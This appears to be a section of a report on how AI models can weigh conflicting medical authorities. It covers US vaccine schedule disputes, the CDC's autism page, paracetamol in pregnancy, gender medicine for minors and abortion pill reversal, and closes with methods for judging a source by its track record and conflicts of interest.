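- **27 May 2025:** Kennedy announced that the CDC would stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for children and pregnant women. For children, the CDC switched to "shared clinical decision-making", in which parents and a clinician decide case by case.
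- **9 June 2025:** Kennedy removed all 17 members of ACIP, and later appointed new ones.
- **December 2025:** The new panel voted to leave hepatitis B vaccination to individual decisions for newborns whose mothers had not tested positive.
- **5 January 2026:** The CDC adopted a new childhood schedule without consulting the panel. Together with the earlier changes, this cut the number of diseases covered by routine vaccination from 17 to 11.
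- **16 March 2026:** A federal judge, Brian Murphy, suspended the new schedule, the appointments of 13 panel members and the panel's votes.
- **10 August 2026:** President Trump signed an executive order with its own list of 11 diseases.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups brought the lawsuit that Judge Murphy decided. The administration did not appeal his suspension of the schedule. On 6 October it asked an appeals court only to lift his block on the appointments to Kennedy's vaccine panel, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). One of the appeal judges doubted that Murphy had properly explained that part of his order. The panel had not met since March.

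Murphy ruled on how officials had made the changes. He found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory panels, and that the CDC could not skip the panel when it rewrote the schedule. He did not decide whether babies need a rotavirus vaccine, so an assistant shouldn't cite the ruling as medical evidence. A lawfully appointed panel could still vote for the same changes. Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that a separate lawsuit by a coalition of states is going ahead.

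The schedule in force in October 2026 was therefore mostly the January 2025 schedule. The main exception is COVID-19 vaccination, which the CDC still leaves to shared decision-making for healthy children. Mosbergen (2026), in *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*, counts 16 diseases on the routine list, consistent with the earlier count of 17 minus COVID-19.

Trump's August order doesn't replace that schedule. Dorit Reiss, a vaccine-law expert whom Mosbergen interviewed, explains that an executive order can instruct agencies but is not a law, and that federal vaccine recommendations go through a separate legal process. But a parent who searches for current advice could easily find the order first, because Trump calls his list the "Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations". The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans*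 (2026) also recommends splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine into three separate injections "once such products are domestically available". An assistant that left out that condition would send parents looking for vaccines they can't get in the United States.

The Academy publishes its own schedule, which recommends COVID-19 vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months. Its president said in August 2026 that no new evidence justified significant changes to the childhood guidance. Kates and Bell (2026), in *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines*, counted 28 states, including the District of Columbia, that had rejected at least some of the CDC's new recommendations by 20 January 2026. Most said they would follow the Academy. The 28 included four states with Republican governors and every state with a Democratic governor except Virginia, whose governor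 had just taken office. The count came before Murphy's ruling, which closed much of the gap between the federal schedule and the Academy's.

Some of the 28 states rely on the same outside advice, so their agreement does not amount to 28 separate reviews of the evidence. *State Vaccine Recommendations* reports that California, Hawaii, Oregon and Washington formed the West Coast Health Alliance, which bases its guidance on advice from national medical organisations. Goldman's argument about copied opinions implies that an alliance that adopts the Academy's schedule adds little evidence for it. The alliance is still an authority on what its members' clinics offer and what their schools require.

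Doctors face the same problem as assistants. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reported in August that many paediatricians felt they could no longer send families to the CDC for trusted information, and that some were writing their own.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years the CDC told readers that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025 it rewrote its page *Autism and Vaccines*. As of September 2026, the agency calls its old statement there that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has not excluded infant vaccines as a cause. Two days after the rewrite, Patient Care Online (2025) noted that another CDC page still told parents that studies "continue to show no relationship", so an assistant could have quoted the CDC accurately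 for either answer.

The old and new wordings differ more in their standard of proof than in their account of the studies. "Studies found no link" describes what researchers saw, while "Studies have not ruled out a link" is true of almost any two things, since no study can exclude a very small effect. A parent who reads the second sentence may think researchers have found something worrying.

The CDC does have a point about some vaccines. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, judged the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal relationship between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Federal reviews in 2014 and 2021 reached the same conclusion. The page's earlier wording, which Good Morning America quotes, covered all vaccines and their ingredients, but researchers have not studied every one of them as closely as the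 MMR vaccine.

Further down the page, the CDC acknowledges that the reviews found no association between MMR and autism, with a high strength of evidence, but objects that the studies were observational and many had flaws. It also cites a large Danish study of aluminium, which some vaccines contain to strengthen the immune response. The study found no increase in neurodevelopmental disorders, but the CDC points to a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born from 2007 to 2018, reported in the supplementary tables. When researchers compare many diagnoses in many groups of children, some comparisons will show a higher risk by chance. A single result like this is weak evidence that vaccines cause autism, though it is a reason to check other data.

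Kennedy has ordered new research, but Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, reported on 17 August that it had yet to produce evidence of a link between vaccines and autism. An assistant can accurately tell parents that large studies of MMR found no link with autism, that some other infant vaccines have been studied less directly, and that nobody has good evidence that any of these vaccines causes it.

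### Paracetamol in pregnancy

On 22 September 2025, President Trump told pregnant women not to take Tylenol, the best-known American brand of paracetamol (acetaminophen), because of a possible link with autism. The FDA announced that it would start changing the drug's label, but it wrote to doctors that although many studies had described an association, nobody had established a causal relationship. It suggested that doctors consider minimising use for low fevers, and told them that paracetamol was the safest of the over-the-counter painkillers and fever reducers in pregnancy. An assistant that followed "the US government" would therefore have had to choose between the president's advice and the FDA's.

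ACOG rejected the warning the same day and told doctors that the drug remained safe and important in pregnancy. Within about a day, British, European and Australian regulators had all confirmed that their advice was unchanged. The European Medicines Agency said women can take paracetamol when they need it, at the lowest effective dose and for the shortest possible time. That is close to what the FDA told doctors. The two regulators differ more on how seriously to take the possible link than on how a woman with a high fever should use the drug.

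Both sides have studies to cite. In a review published in August 2025, Prada and colleagues examined 46 studies of paracetamol use in pregnancy and children's development. Of these, 27 reported a link with a developmental problem. The review recommended cautious, limited use, not a ban. One of the researchers had been a paid expert for families suing Tylenol's makers.

Most of these studies are hard to interpret because women who take paracetamol differ from women who don't. They have more fevers, infections and migraines, and some of these problems, or the genes behind them, may affect the child's development. Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024) tried to account for this using records of almost 2.5 million Swedish children. In an ordinary comparison, children whose mothers had used paracetamol were about 5% more likely to be diagnosed with autism. The researchers then compared siblings whose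 mother had taken the drug in one pregnancy and not in another. Among these siblings, who share a mother, a home and about half their genes, the difference in autism diagnoses disappeared.

The Swedish study has a weakness too. Its records showed paracetamol use in only about 7.5% of pregnancies, whereas surveys elsewhere often find it in half or more. Many mothers counted as non-users had probably taken some, which would make a real effect harder to detect. But D'Antonio and colleagues pooled the sibling comparisons in a review published in January 2026 and also found no increase in autism. The evidence is better than it was when Prada and colleagues wrote, and it suggests that the drug is not a cause.

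Advising pregnant women to avoid paracetamol also carries risks. High fever early in pregnancy is associated with some birth defects, and the FDA warns against ibuprofen and similar painkillers from about 20 weeks because they can harm the baby's kidneys. A woman who reads only that experts disagree about paracetamol might leave a fever untreated or take a riskier drug.

### Gender medicine for minors

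In Britain, the National Health Service asked Hilary Cass, a senior paediatrician, to review its gender services for children. For her final report in April 2024, researchers at the University of York examined 50 studies of puberty blockers and 53 of hormones, and rated only one study in each group as high quality. Cass recommended giving blockers only within research. She advised extreme caution about giving hormones before 18, but kept them as an option from 16.

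The US health department published its own review in May 2025 and a peer-reviewed version that November. The review found the evidence of benefit very uncertain and favoured psychotherapy. Trump ordered it in the executive order that condemned the treatments, which gives readers a reason to check it against other work. However, its rating of the evidence is close to that of the York team, which did not work for Trump.

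American professional bodies have diverged. In 2018 the American Academy of Pediatrics supported access to puberty blockers, hormones and, case by case, surgery. It reaffirmed that policy in 2023 and said it would commission a systematic review. The Endocrine Society's guideline dates from 2017. The World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), whose members treat transgender patients, published its current standards in 2022. They also support medical treatment for some adolescents after an assessment. In February 2026 the American Society of Plastic Surgeons advised its members to delay gender surgery until patients are at least 19. The American Medical Association then agreed that surgery should generally wait until adulthood.

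European practice is also mixed. Finland made psychological support the first treatment in 2020 and allows blockers and hormones case by case. Sweden's health board restricted blockers and hormones to exceptional cases and research in 2022, and Denmark became more cautious in 2023. But specialists from Germany, Austria and Switzerland published a joint guideline in March 2025 that supports blockers for carefully assessed adolescents, and French paediatric endocrinologists took a similar position a few months earlier. It is therefore wrong to say either that Europe has turned against this treatment or that the world's experts support it.

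### Separating the evidence from the decision

Authorities can disagree about how good the evidence is, or they can agree that it is weak and disagree about what to do. Rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children, shows how the second kind of disagreement arises. *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) compares four Nordic countries that had similar amounts of the disease before vaccination. Denmark counted over a thousand hospital admissions a year but only about one death every five years. Because its programme aims to prevent death and lasting harm, it does not recommend the vaccine for all babies. Finland, Norway and Sweden do, because they also count the hospital stays the vaccine prevents. Danish and Swedish officials could therefore agree on all the figures and still disagree about whether to recommend the vaccine.

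The dispute over gender medicine is largely of this kind. Using GRADE, the Endocrine Society rated its own evidence for puberty blockers as low-certainty and recommended them only conditionally. It strongly recommended hormones for suitable adolescents, also on low-certainty evidence. Critics object to basing a strong recommendation on weak evidence, and they can do so without disputing any of the studies.

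Researchers at McMaster University in Canada, among them Gordon Guyatt, who helped create GRADE, published reviews in 2025 that found mostly very low certainty evidence on the effects of puberty blockers and hormones. Opponents of the treatment cited the reviews to support bans. Guyatt and his colleagues replied that it was "unconscionable" to forbid doctors to provide the care, since patients could still decide with their doctors under uncertainty. Supporters of restrictions argue from similar ratings that doctors shouldn't give children drugs with possible lasting effects, including on fertility, until the drugs have been shown to help.

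A little arithmetic shows why a better estimate may not end this argument. Let *p* be the chance that a treatment helps, *b* the value of the benefit if it does, and *h* the cost of the harm if it doesn't. Treatment is worth choosing when

$$p \times b > (1-p) \times h, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{h}{b+h}$$

Suppose two parents both put the chance that puberty blockers will help their child at 60%. One thinks the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, so treatment is worth choosing if its chance of helping is above 50%, which it is. The other thinks the harm is three times as large as the benefit, which raises the threshold to 75%, and declines. The 60% figure is invented, and real choices have more than two outcomes.

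Part of the gender dispute is still about evidence. Some of Cass's critics argue that reviewers set too high a standard for paediatric care, where evidence is often weak, and that a placebo trial of puberty blockers would fail because patients can see whether puberty has stopped. Neither objection makes the existing studies stronger, but both affect what research doctors should wait for. The dispute over paracetamol and autism is more purely about evidence, because almost nobody would have a moral reason to keep the warning if researchers showed convincingly that paracetamol did not cause autism.

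### Five ways to break the tie

A developer could write any of five rules into an assistant's instructions. The table applies each rule to questions about vaccines for an American baby, fever in pregnancy and puberty blockers for a 15-year-old.

| Rule | Vaccines | Paracetamol | Puberty blockers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the national authority | The schedule changes twice in ten weeks | Americans hear a warning about a drug that Britons hear is safe | Accurate on access in England; US federal and state policies conflict |
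| Follow the college | Clear, and close to the schedule in force | Clear: use it when needed | Specialist bodies differ between countries |
| Follow most comparable countries | Depends on which countries count and why they chose | Clear, and the same as the college | Europe is divided |
| Follow the best systematic review | Strong on MMR and autism, but reviews don't set a schedule | Reviews from 2025 and 2026 differ in emphasis | Very low certainty, and no decision |
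| Report the split | False balance on autism | May leave a fever untreated | Often the most accurate answer |

The national authority has an advantage over every other source because its decisions affect what people can get. American health insurers must cover the vaccines that ACIP recommends. *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026), from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, adds that major insurers had promised to honour the pre-2026 schedule until the end of 2026, so a parent planning a vaccination for January 2027 should check whether it will be covered. But an assistant that took its medical advice from the same authority would have changed what it told parents about rotavirus between 4 and 6 January 2026 and changed it back after 16 March, although no new study of the vaccine explains either change.

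Following the college's guidance avoids those reversals and gives the pregnant woman a usable answer. But relying on a professional body works badly when its guidance has fallen behind the evidence. An assistant that relied on the Academy's 2018 policy would miss the reviews of puberty blockers that York and McMaster have published since.

Comparing advice across similar countries works well as a check for paracetamol, since several regulators with their own staff kept the same advice, although they had read many of the same studies. The US health department also compared countries to justify the January vaccine schedule. Its officials looked at 20 "peer, developed nations" and called a vaccine "consensus" only if all of them recommended it, which is a much stricter test than a majority. Under that test, Denmark's decision not to recommend the rotavirus vaccine is enough to keep it off the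 list, however many other countries recommend it.

The officials didn't apply their test consistently either. Ten of the eleven diseases on Trump's list passed it, but chickenpox did not. The Congressional Research Service found no clear definition of a peer nation in the comparison, and very little about American health care or how common the diseases are in the United States. Defenders can fairly reply that other rich countries keep children healthy with fewer routine vaccines, and that Americans should ask why their country recommends more. For rotavirus, one answer is that before the vaccine arrived in 2006, the disease hospitalized 55,000 to 70,000 American children under five each year and killed 20 to 60.

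**The best systematic review** is the right place to look for facts, but someone has to decide which review is best. Date and method help with that choice. For example, a review that pools sibling comparisons addresses the main weakness of the paracetamol studies, so an assistant has reason to prefer it regardless of its result. But even a perfect review doesn't give advice. A family that reads "the certainty is very low" still doesn't know whether to wait or whom to see.

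**Reporting the split** suits puberty blockers, on which health authorities that accept similar evidence have made different choices. It also seems the safest rule for a company that wants to avoid complaints from either side. But on vaccines and autism, it would give the CDC's new wording the same space as decades of MMR research. It can also delay a family's decision. Babies normally need their first rotavirus dose before they are 15 weeks old, and a parent who waits for the authorities to agree will probably miss that deadline.

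No single rule works for all three topics, but an assistant can use different sources for different parts of a question, taking the facts from recent systematic reviews and the law, cost and availability from the national or state authority. When someone has to act soon, the professional body's advice is a sensible default unless the reviews contradict it. When authorities accept similar evidence but choose differently, their disagreement is worth reporting as long as the assistant explains what each side prioritizes.

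It also helps to ask why a source changed or kept its position. The CDC rewrote its autism page without a new study showing a link to vaccines. The plastic surgeons had a better reason to change their advice, because several reviews had found the evidence weak. The Academy has kept its gender policy after the same reviews. An assistant that distrusts the CDC because of its rewrite should also be willing to say that the Academy's policy predates much of the research.

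Such an answer could be short for a parent in Ohio who asks whether her two-month-old needs the rotavirus vaccine. The CDC schedule in force and the Academy both recommend it, while Trump's August order leaves the decision to parents and doctors. The vaccine causes a bowel obstruction that needs hospital treatment in about one in 20,000 to one in 100,000 babies. Researchers estimate that it prevents at least a hundred hospital stays for each one it causes. The baby's doctor can give it, but there is an age limit, so the parent should ask soon. She can still say no, and she doesn't need to understand the lawsuit to decide.

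### A test of five chatbots

The best-known test of chatbots on disputed medical topics dates from February 2025, before most of these conflicts began. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* summarises the study, which appeared in *BMJ Open*. Researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions on each of five subjects, and collected 250 answers. They worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. Two experts in each subject rated the answers against the scientific consensus.

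The experts found 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. Vaccine questions produced some of the best answers, followed by cancer, while nutrition and athletic performance produced the worst. Grok gave highly problematic answers more often than expected by chance, and Gemini gave the fewest. The chatbots almost always sounded confident and refused only two questions. Ordinary users don't usually try to trip a chatbot up, so they would probably see a lower failure rate. All five companies have since released much stronger models.

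The good vaccine score needs careful interpretation. In February 2025 the CDC, the Academy and the state health departments still gave nearly the same advice, so a chatbot could score well by repeating any of them. The experts also had an agreed answer to mark against. The test therefore could not distinguish a chatbot that had learned the evidence from one that had learned to repeat the CDC. A test could now do so because the CDC has rewritten its autism page.

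Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. Parents now face questions more like the open-ended "Which vaccines should my baby have, and whose advice should I follow?" than "Do vaccines cause autism?", which is closed and has one defensible answer.

An assistant's answer may also depend on whether it searches the web. Without a search, a model trained mainly on older text will tend to repeat the CDC's former statement that there is no link between vaccines and autism. With a search, the same model may find the new page and report that the question is open. It can name the CDC as its source in both cases. A developer can check for this by asking the assistant, with search on and off, whether vaccines cause autism and what the CDC currently says about it. Only the answer to the second question should have changed in November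 2025.

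## Judging claimed experts by track record and conflicts of interest

When experts on both sides of a dispute hold impressive titles, an assistant can check whether each expert's past claims came true, whether they admit mistakes and what they gain when people believe them. This is hard to do for abortion pill reversal, since many of the people who have studied the treatment either oppose abortion or work for organisations that provide it.

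### What a track record can show

Goldman's eclipse example showed that even someone who knows nothing about a field can later check some of its claims. He applies the point to repairs too, since anyone can feel whether a repaired air conditioner cools the room. Repeated success is hard to attribute to luck when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor chooses among thousands of medicines.

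A novice can see whether a patient recovers, but Goldman's test also requires seeing that the treated system recovers "faster than untreated systems do". A woman who takes progesterone after mifepristone and has a baby can't tell whether she would have had the baby anyway. In February 2026 Heartbeat International announced that more than 8,000 women had used its network to try to continue their pregnancies, according to The Washington Times (2026). A related headline in the same newspaper described this as 8,000 pregnancies saved. Both can be correct only if nearly every attempt succeeded, but supporters' own largest study reported a success rate of 48%. Even an accurate count of births wouldn't show how many of the pregnancies would have continued without progesterone.

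It is also unclear how well a good record in one subject predicts accuracy in another. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) proposes, half in jest, investing on the advice of economists who were right early about when people settled the Americas, which should work if sorting good evidence from bad is a general skill. An assistant would be safer judging a source by its record on similar claims. A college's good record on drug side effects, for example, is a better reason to trust its next statement about side effects than its forecasts about abortion law.

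### Anderson's criteria

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, gives laypeople ways to judge experts besides their results. She uses climate change as her case study and wanted tests that anyone with a high-school education and web access could apply. Her tests are whether a source has the relevant expertise, is honest, and answers objections from others who know the field.

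Anderson ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to active researchers and the leaders whose methods became standard. The weight they deserve rises steeply near the top. Conflicts of interest count against a source's honesty, as do faked data, cherry-picked figures and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Her remaining test, epistemic responsibility, counts against people who avoid peer review, take their ideas to the press before showing them to experts, or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it.

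In Anderson's example, a critic of evolution says that no transitional fossils exist, and a palaeontologist lists a series linking a four-legged land animal to modern whales. If the critic only repeats the claim, a listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that he hasn't answered the palaeontologist. But this test mostly catches careless dissenters. Anderson concedes that the critic would pass it by replying that two of the animals were reptiles, which is false but sounds like an answer.

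Organised dissenters can also pass tests such as peer review. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Abortion pill reversal controversy heats up with new study* (2018), the largest study in favour of abortion pill reversal passed peer review at *Issues in Law & Medicine*, a journal with ties to AAPLOG, an association of doctors who oppose abortion. An assistant that checked only whether the study was peer reviewed would miss those ties.

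Experts also tend to have conflicts of interest in their own field. The people who know most about mifepristone are often those who prescribe it or advise its maker, so the same researcher can score high on Anderson's tests for expertise and lose points on her tests for honesty. Goldman treats bias as decisive only when a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the rival is, and no other basis for choosing between them. He worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because outsiders can hardly detect it and the field's members will all vouch for one another.

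Coady's point that dependent opinions can still add evidence suggests also checking how well a body that does no research of its own has chosen which researchers to follow. If it has several times followed those who turned out to be right, when others did not, its next choice deserves some weight.

### A procedure for checking a source

Goldman's and Anderson's tests can be turned into five steps for a developer or an assistant with web search:

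1. Collect dated claims. Take every checkable claim from one document, such as a guideline or a court submission, so that nobody can pick out only the hits or only the misses.
2. Check each claim against later evidence, preferably evidence that the source did not produce.
3. Look for retractions and corrections, and read the reasons. Invented data make a paper's numbers worthless, while missing ethics paperwork does not. A source that publishes its own corrections deserves some credit for it.
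4. Note who paid for the work, who employs the researchers, and what moral or political aim their organisation has.
5. Give extra weight to anything the source concedes against its own interest.

If a reliable source gets 90% of its checkable claims right and an unreliable one gets 60% right, each correct claim multiplies the odds that a source is reliable by 90/60, or 1.5. Each wrong claim multiplies them by 10/40, or 0.25. A source that starts at even odds and gets four claims right reaches odds of about 5 to 1, an 84% probability of being reliable. One mistake lowers that to 56%. A few successes on easy claims therefore prove little, but a single clear failure matters a good deal if the claim was hard enough that an unreliable source would often have got it wrong.

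The same arithmetic explains the last step. Suppose an abortion-rights group and a researcher who offers abortion pill reversal both say that good evidence for the treatment is lacking. The group might say so 95% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false, which would raise a 50% probability only to 58%. The researcher might say so 40% of the time if it were true and 4% of the time if it were false, which would raise it to 91%. These figures are invented, but they show that the ratio between the two rates matters, so a statement is informative when the source would rarely have made it if it were false.

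### Delgado's case series

In *Progesterone Use to Reverse the Effects of Mifepristone* (2012), Delgado and Davenport reported four births among six women and said they had lost touch with a seventh. In 2017 two Australian researchers, Garratt and Turner, reported on three more women, two of whom gave birth.

The larger series, *A Case Series Detailing the Successful Reversal of the Effects of Mifepristone* (Delgado, Condly and colleagues, 2018), drew on 1,668 calls to a telephone hotline from interested women over four years. Of those women, 754 started progesterone. The researchers excluded 38 ineligible women, 112 who lost contact before 20 weeks, and 57 who changed their minds again and completed the abortion. Of the remaining 547 women, 257 gave birth and four were still pregnant after 20 weeks when contact ended, which gives the 48%. If all 112 missing women had lost their pregnancies,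 the rate would fall to 40%.

Delgado and colleagues compared the 48% with a 25% survival rate for mifepristone alone, which they took from older studies. The comparison depends on who got into the series. Suppose that 100 women take mifepristone and 40 of their pregnancies would continue with no treatment at all. By the time the women reach a doctor, 30 pregnancies have already ended. If the doctor scans everyone and treats only the 70 whose pregnancies are still viable, 40 of those 70 will continue even if the treatment does nothing:

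$$\frac{40}{100-30} = \frac{40}{70} \approx 57\%$$

A useless drug would appear to raise the rate from 40% to 57%.

The researchers raise this problem themselves. They reply that some women started progesterone without a scan, and that some of those pregnancies must already have ended, which would lower the success rate. They did not know how many women had been scanned. Their reply is partly persuasive, because for selection alone to turn a true untreated rate of 25% into 48%, 48 of every 100 pregnancies would have to end before enrolment, which seems a lot within 72 hours. But if the true untreated rate were 40%, only 17 in 100 would have to.

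So the dispute is largely about the untreated rate. In *Continuing pregnancy after mifepristone and "reversal" of first-trimester medical abortion*, Grossman, White, Harris and colleagues (2015) reviewed older trials in which between 8% and 46% of pregnancies continued. Delgado and colleagues object that many of those trials counted any incomplete abortion as a continuing pregnancy. In the eight trials that they consider adequate, the range was 8% to 25%. This is a substantive answer of the kind Anderson asks for. But Delgado and colleagues also report that embryos survive mifepristone more often as pregnancy advances, and they still used one comparison rate for every stage. In their own data, the success rate rose from 25% at five weeks, the same as the comparison rate, to 77% at nine weeks.

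Their figures on dose are weaker still. Pregnancies continued for 24 of the 50 women who had one injection and for 17 of the 19 who had eleven or more. A woman whose pregnancy ended in the first week had no reason to come back for an eleventh injection, so the difference doesn't show that more progesterone works better.

Delgado has a clear interest in the treatment, as he is medical director of an organisation that runs a pregnancy centre and helped found the network that refers women for it. The journal temporarily withdrew the 2018 paper over its ethical approval, as Retraction Watch's *Study claiming abortion reversal is safe and effective temporarily withdrawn* (2018) reported. That counts against the researchers' care, but it doesn't change the 48%. Supporters' publicity fails Anderson's honesty test more clearly. *New Abortion Pill Reversal Study Shows a 68% Success Rate* (2018), from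 FIAMC, an international federation of Catholic doctors, uses the result for the best subgroup, which had 31 women, in its headline.

### The randomised trial

*Mifepristone Antagonization With Progesterone to Prevent Medical Abortion* (Creinin, Hou and colleagues, 2020) avoided most of these problems. The researchers recruited women who had already arranged a surgical abortion and were willing to delay it by about two weeks. Everyone had a scan showing cardiac activity, took mifepristone, and a day later began taking either progesterone or a placebo. Neither the women nor the investigators knew which. The researchers planned to enrol 40 women but stopped at 12 because of the third severe haemorrhage.

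| | Progesterone (6 women) | Placebo (6 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy continuing at two weeks | 4 | 2 |
| Severe haemorrhage | 1, who needed no treatment | 2, who both needed an emergency procedure to empty the uterus; one also needed a transfusion |
| Left early because of symptoms | 1 | 1 |

The pregnancy results favour progesterone, but a trial of this size would show a gap at least this large more than half the time even if progesterone had no effect. The bleeding results don't suggest that progesterone is dangerous, since two of the three haemorrhages happened without it. Creinin and colleagues concluded that the danger comes from taking mifepristone without misoprostol.

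Turner (2024) builds on this in *Challenging misleading information about 'abortion reversal'*, arguing that progesterone should be compared with waiting, not with completing the abortion, because a woman who has taken mifepristone and refuses misoprostol already faces the bleeding risk. This is right for a woman who has firmly decided to continue the pregnancy. One who is still undecided also needs to know that completing the abortion carries less risk of severe bleeding than stopping after mifepristone.

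The trial's researchers had interests of their own. Creinin advises Danco, which sells mifepristone, and two colleagues worked for abortion providers, one of them Planned Parenthood. The Society of Family Planning funded the trial and lists a grant of $401,764 in *A randomized trial of mifepristone antagonization with high-dose progesterone*. Yet the researchers reported no noticeable difference in side effects between progesterone and placebo, and wrote that doctors "should not dismiss mifepristone antagonization as impossible". Turner, who is on the other side and has run a trial of the treatment, concedes that good evidence of benefit is lacking. These admissions are the most useful statements in the dispute, though each also supports a case for more research, and both men do research.

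### The 2023 review and newer studies

Stifani and Lavelanet (2023), in *Reversal of medication abortion with progesterone*, pooled the trial and the three case series. Among pregnancies of up to seven weeks, 125 of 297 continued with progesterone (42%), compared with 7 of 32 with mifepristone alone (22%). Stifani and Lavelanet concluded that the progesterone rate was not significantly higher, but that wording is open to challenge. A standard test on those totals gives a p-value of about 0.03, which researchers usually call significant. If the underlying rates were equal, a gap this large would appear about three times in 100.

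Still, a significant difference between two unlike groups doesn't show that progesterone works. Thirty of the 32 untreated women came from a 1988 study that only included pregnancies up to 49 days, or exactly seven weeks. If Delgado and colleagues counted completed weeks, as doctors usually do, their seven-week group ran up to 55 days. Without that group, their rate falls to 71 of 189, or 38%, against 7 of 30, or 23%, in the 1988 study, and chance could easily explain the gap. Selection by ultrasound would shrink the gap further. For later pregnancies, the review had only four untreated women, and two of their pregnancies continued. Turner fairly objects to drawing any statistical conclusion from four people.

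Two newer studies give supporters some encouragement. *Progesterone after mifepristone*, by Turner, Garratt and colleagues, describes six Australian women treated in 2020 and 2021. Five were still pregnant after two weeks, with no serious side effects, but the study had no comparison group, and all six pregnancies were alive at the first scan. *Progesterone-mediated reversal of mifepristone-induced pregnancy termination in a rat model* (Camilleri and Sammut, 2023) reports that giving rats progesterone after mifepristone appeared to reverse the drug's effects. This makes the idea biologically plausible but doesn't show how often it would work in women.

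An assistant that calls the treatment unproven can therefore add that it may have a modest benefit, but it should not tell a woman that her chance of success is 48% or 68%. Because of the bleeding risk, she also needs a clinician who can respond quickly.

### Claims from supporters of abortion access

Campaign for Accountability concludes that progesterone after mifepristone is "neither necessary nor safe". The claim that it is unsafe relies largely on the three haemorrhages, but the group doesn't mention that two of the women were taking a placebo. The claim that it is unnecessary relies partly on the statement that close to 50% of women may carry to term after mifepristone alone, which is the top of a range that starts at 8% in Grossman and colleagues' review. The group also writes that women entered the 2018 series only after a scan had confirmed a viable pregnancy, although some women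 in the paper started treatment without one. All three errors favour the group's side, just as the 68% headline favours the other. Campaign for Accountability's transcripts of chatbot answers are still good evidence, because readers can check them without trusting its medical summary.

Another common claim is that almost nobody changes her mind after taking mifepristone. This is probably rare, but nobody has measured how rare. Creinin and colleagues put the share of women who choose to continue their pregnancies after taking the drug below 0.005%. Turner traces the often-quoted figure of 0.004% to a personal communication from the drug's distributor. Outsiders can't check that figure, and the company has an interest in a low number. He points to a British study in which 21 of 2,743 women, or 0.77%, took mifepristone alone and did not abort. He also cites 2,614 American contacts with Heartbeat's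 service in 2022. Neither figure reliably shows how many women change their minds, because the British researchers did not record how those pregnancies ended, and Heartbeat's count is unverified and includes women who only asked for information.

### Disputed studies of mifepristone's safety

In February 2024 the academic publisher Sage retracted three papers by James Studnicki, of the anti-abortion Charlotte Lozier Institute, and his colleagues. In the best known, they used records from Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and reported that the rate of abortion-related emergency visits after mifepristone rose by more than 500% between 2002 and 2015. A federal judge had cited two of the papers in April 2023 when he tried to suspend the drug's approval. Sage gave undeclared conflicts of interest as one reason for the retractions, and found that a peer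 reviewer also had ties to the institute. Experts Sage consulted also found errors in the studies' design and analysis. Studnicki and his colleagues replied that they had named their employer in the papers and that the retractions were political.

Even if they are right about the politics, the criticism of the analysis still needs an answer. A woman may go to hospital worried about bleeding and go home without treatment, so an emergency visit doesn't always mean a serious complication. In a 2015 study of nearly 55,000 abortions of all types covered by California's Medicaid programme, Upadhyay and colleagues found that about 6.4% were followed by an emergency visit within six weeks, but only 0.87% by a visit for an abortion-related complication. Researchers on opposite sides could each quote an accurate number from that study and leave very different impressions. An assistant that finds the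 judge's ruling in a search also needs to check the papers' current status, because the ruling came ten months before the retractions.

In April 2025 the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington that opposes abortion, published an analysis of insurance claims for 865,727 mifepristone abortions. The center reported that 10.93% of the women had a serious adverse event within 45 days, compared with less than 0.5% on the drug's label. It published the analysis itself, without outside peer review, and did not name the database, so other researchers could not easily repeat the work. Anderson would count both against it. The 10.93% figure includes emergency visits and a broad category of other abortion-related complications. Sepsis and blood transfusion, which few people would dispute are serious, each affected 0.15% of the women or fewer.

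Defenders of the report reasonably point out that a clinic may never learn that a patient went to a distant hospital, while her insurer will have the bill. Supporters of the drug have interests too, since Danco sells it and many of the researchers who study it provide abortions. An assistant can treat both sides the same way by checking which events each study counted and comparing only the same kinds of events. On that basis, the claim that one woman in ten suffers a serious complication is not credible as it stands, but the insurance data may still be worth analysing again if another team can get them.

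### Where the method runs out

Few medical claims are as easy to check as an air conditioner repair. Delgado and colleagues called the treatment "safe and effective" in 2018, and as of early 2026 nobody had run a trial large enough to show whether they were right. It would therefore be unfair to score their claim as wrong, or to score ACOG's statement that such claims "are not based on science" as right. An assistant that counts only settled claims will often have just a handful for each organisation, and the arithmetic above shows that one mistake can then change an organisation's score a lot.

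Whoever chooses which claims to check can also make a record look good or bad. A critic of the American Academy of Pediatrics will start with its advice on peanuts, while an admirer will start with a different claim. Taking all the claims from one dated document helps, but the choice of document can still bias the result.

New organisations have no track record of their own. The West Coast Health Alliance, which several states formed to issue their own vaccine guidance, can point only to the records of its member states and of the medical organisations it follows. A new dissenting group would have to rely on its founders' earlier work. Strictly requiring a track record would exclude the rare newcomer who is right.

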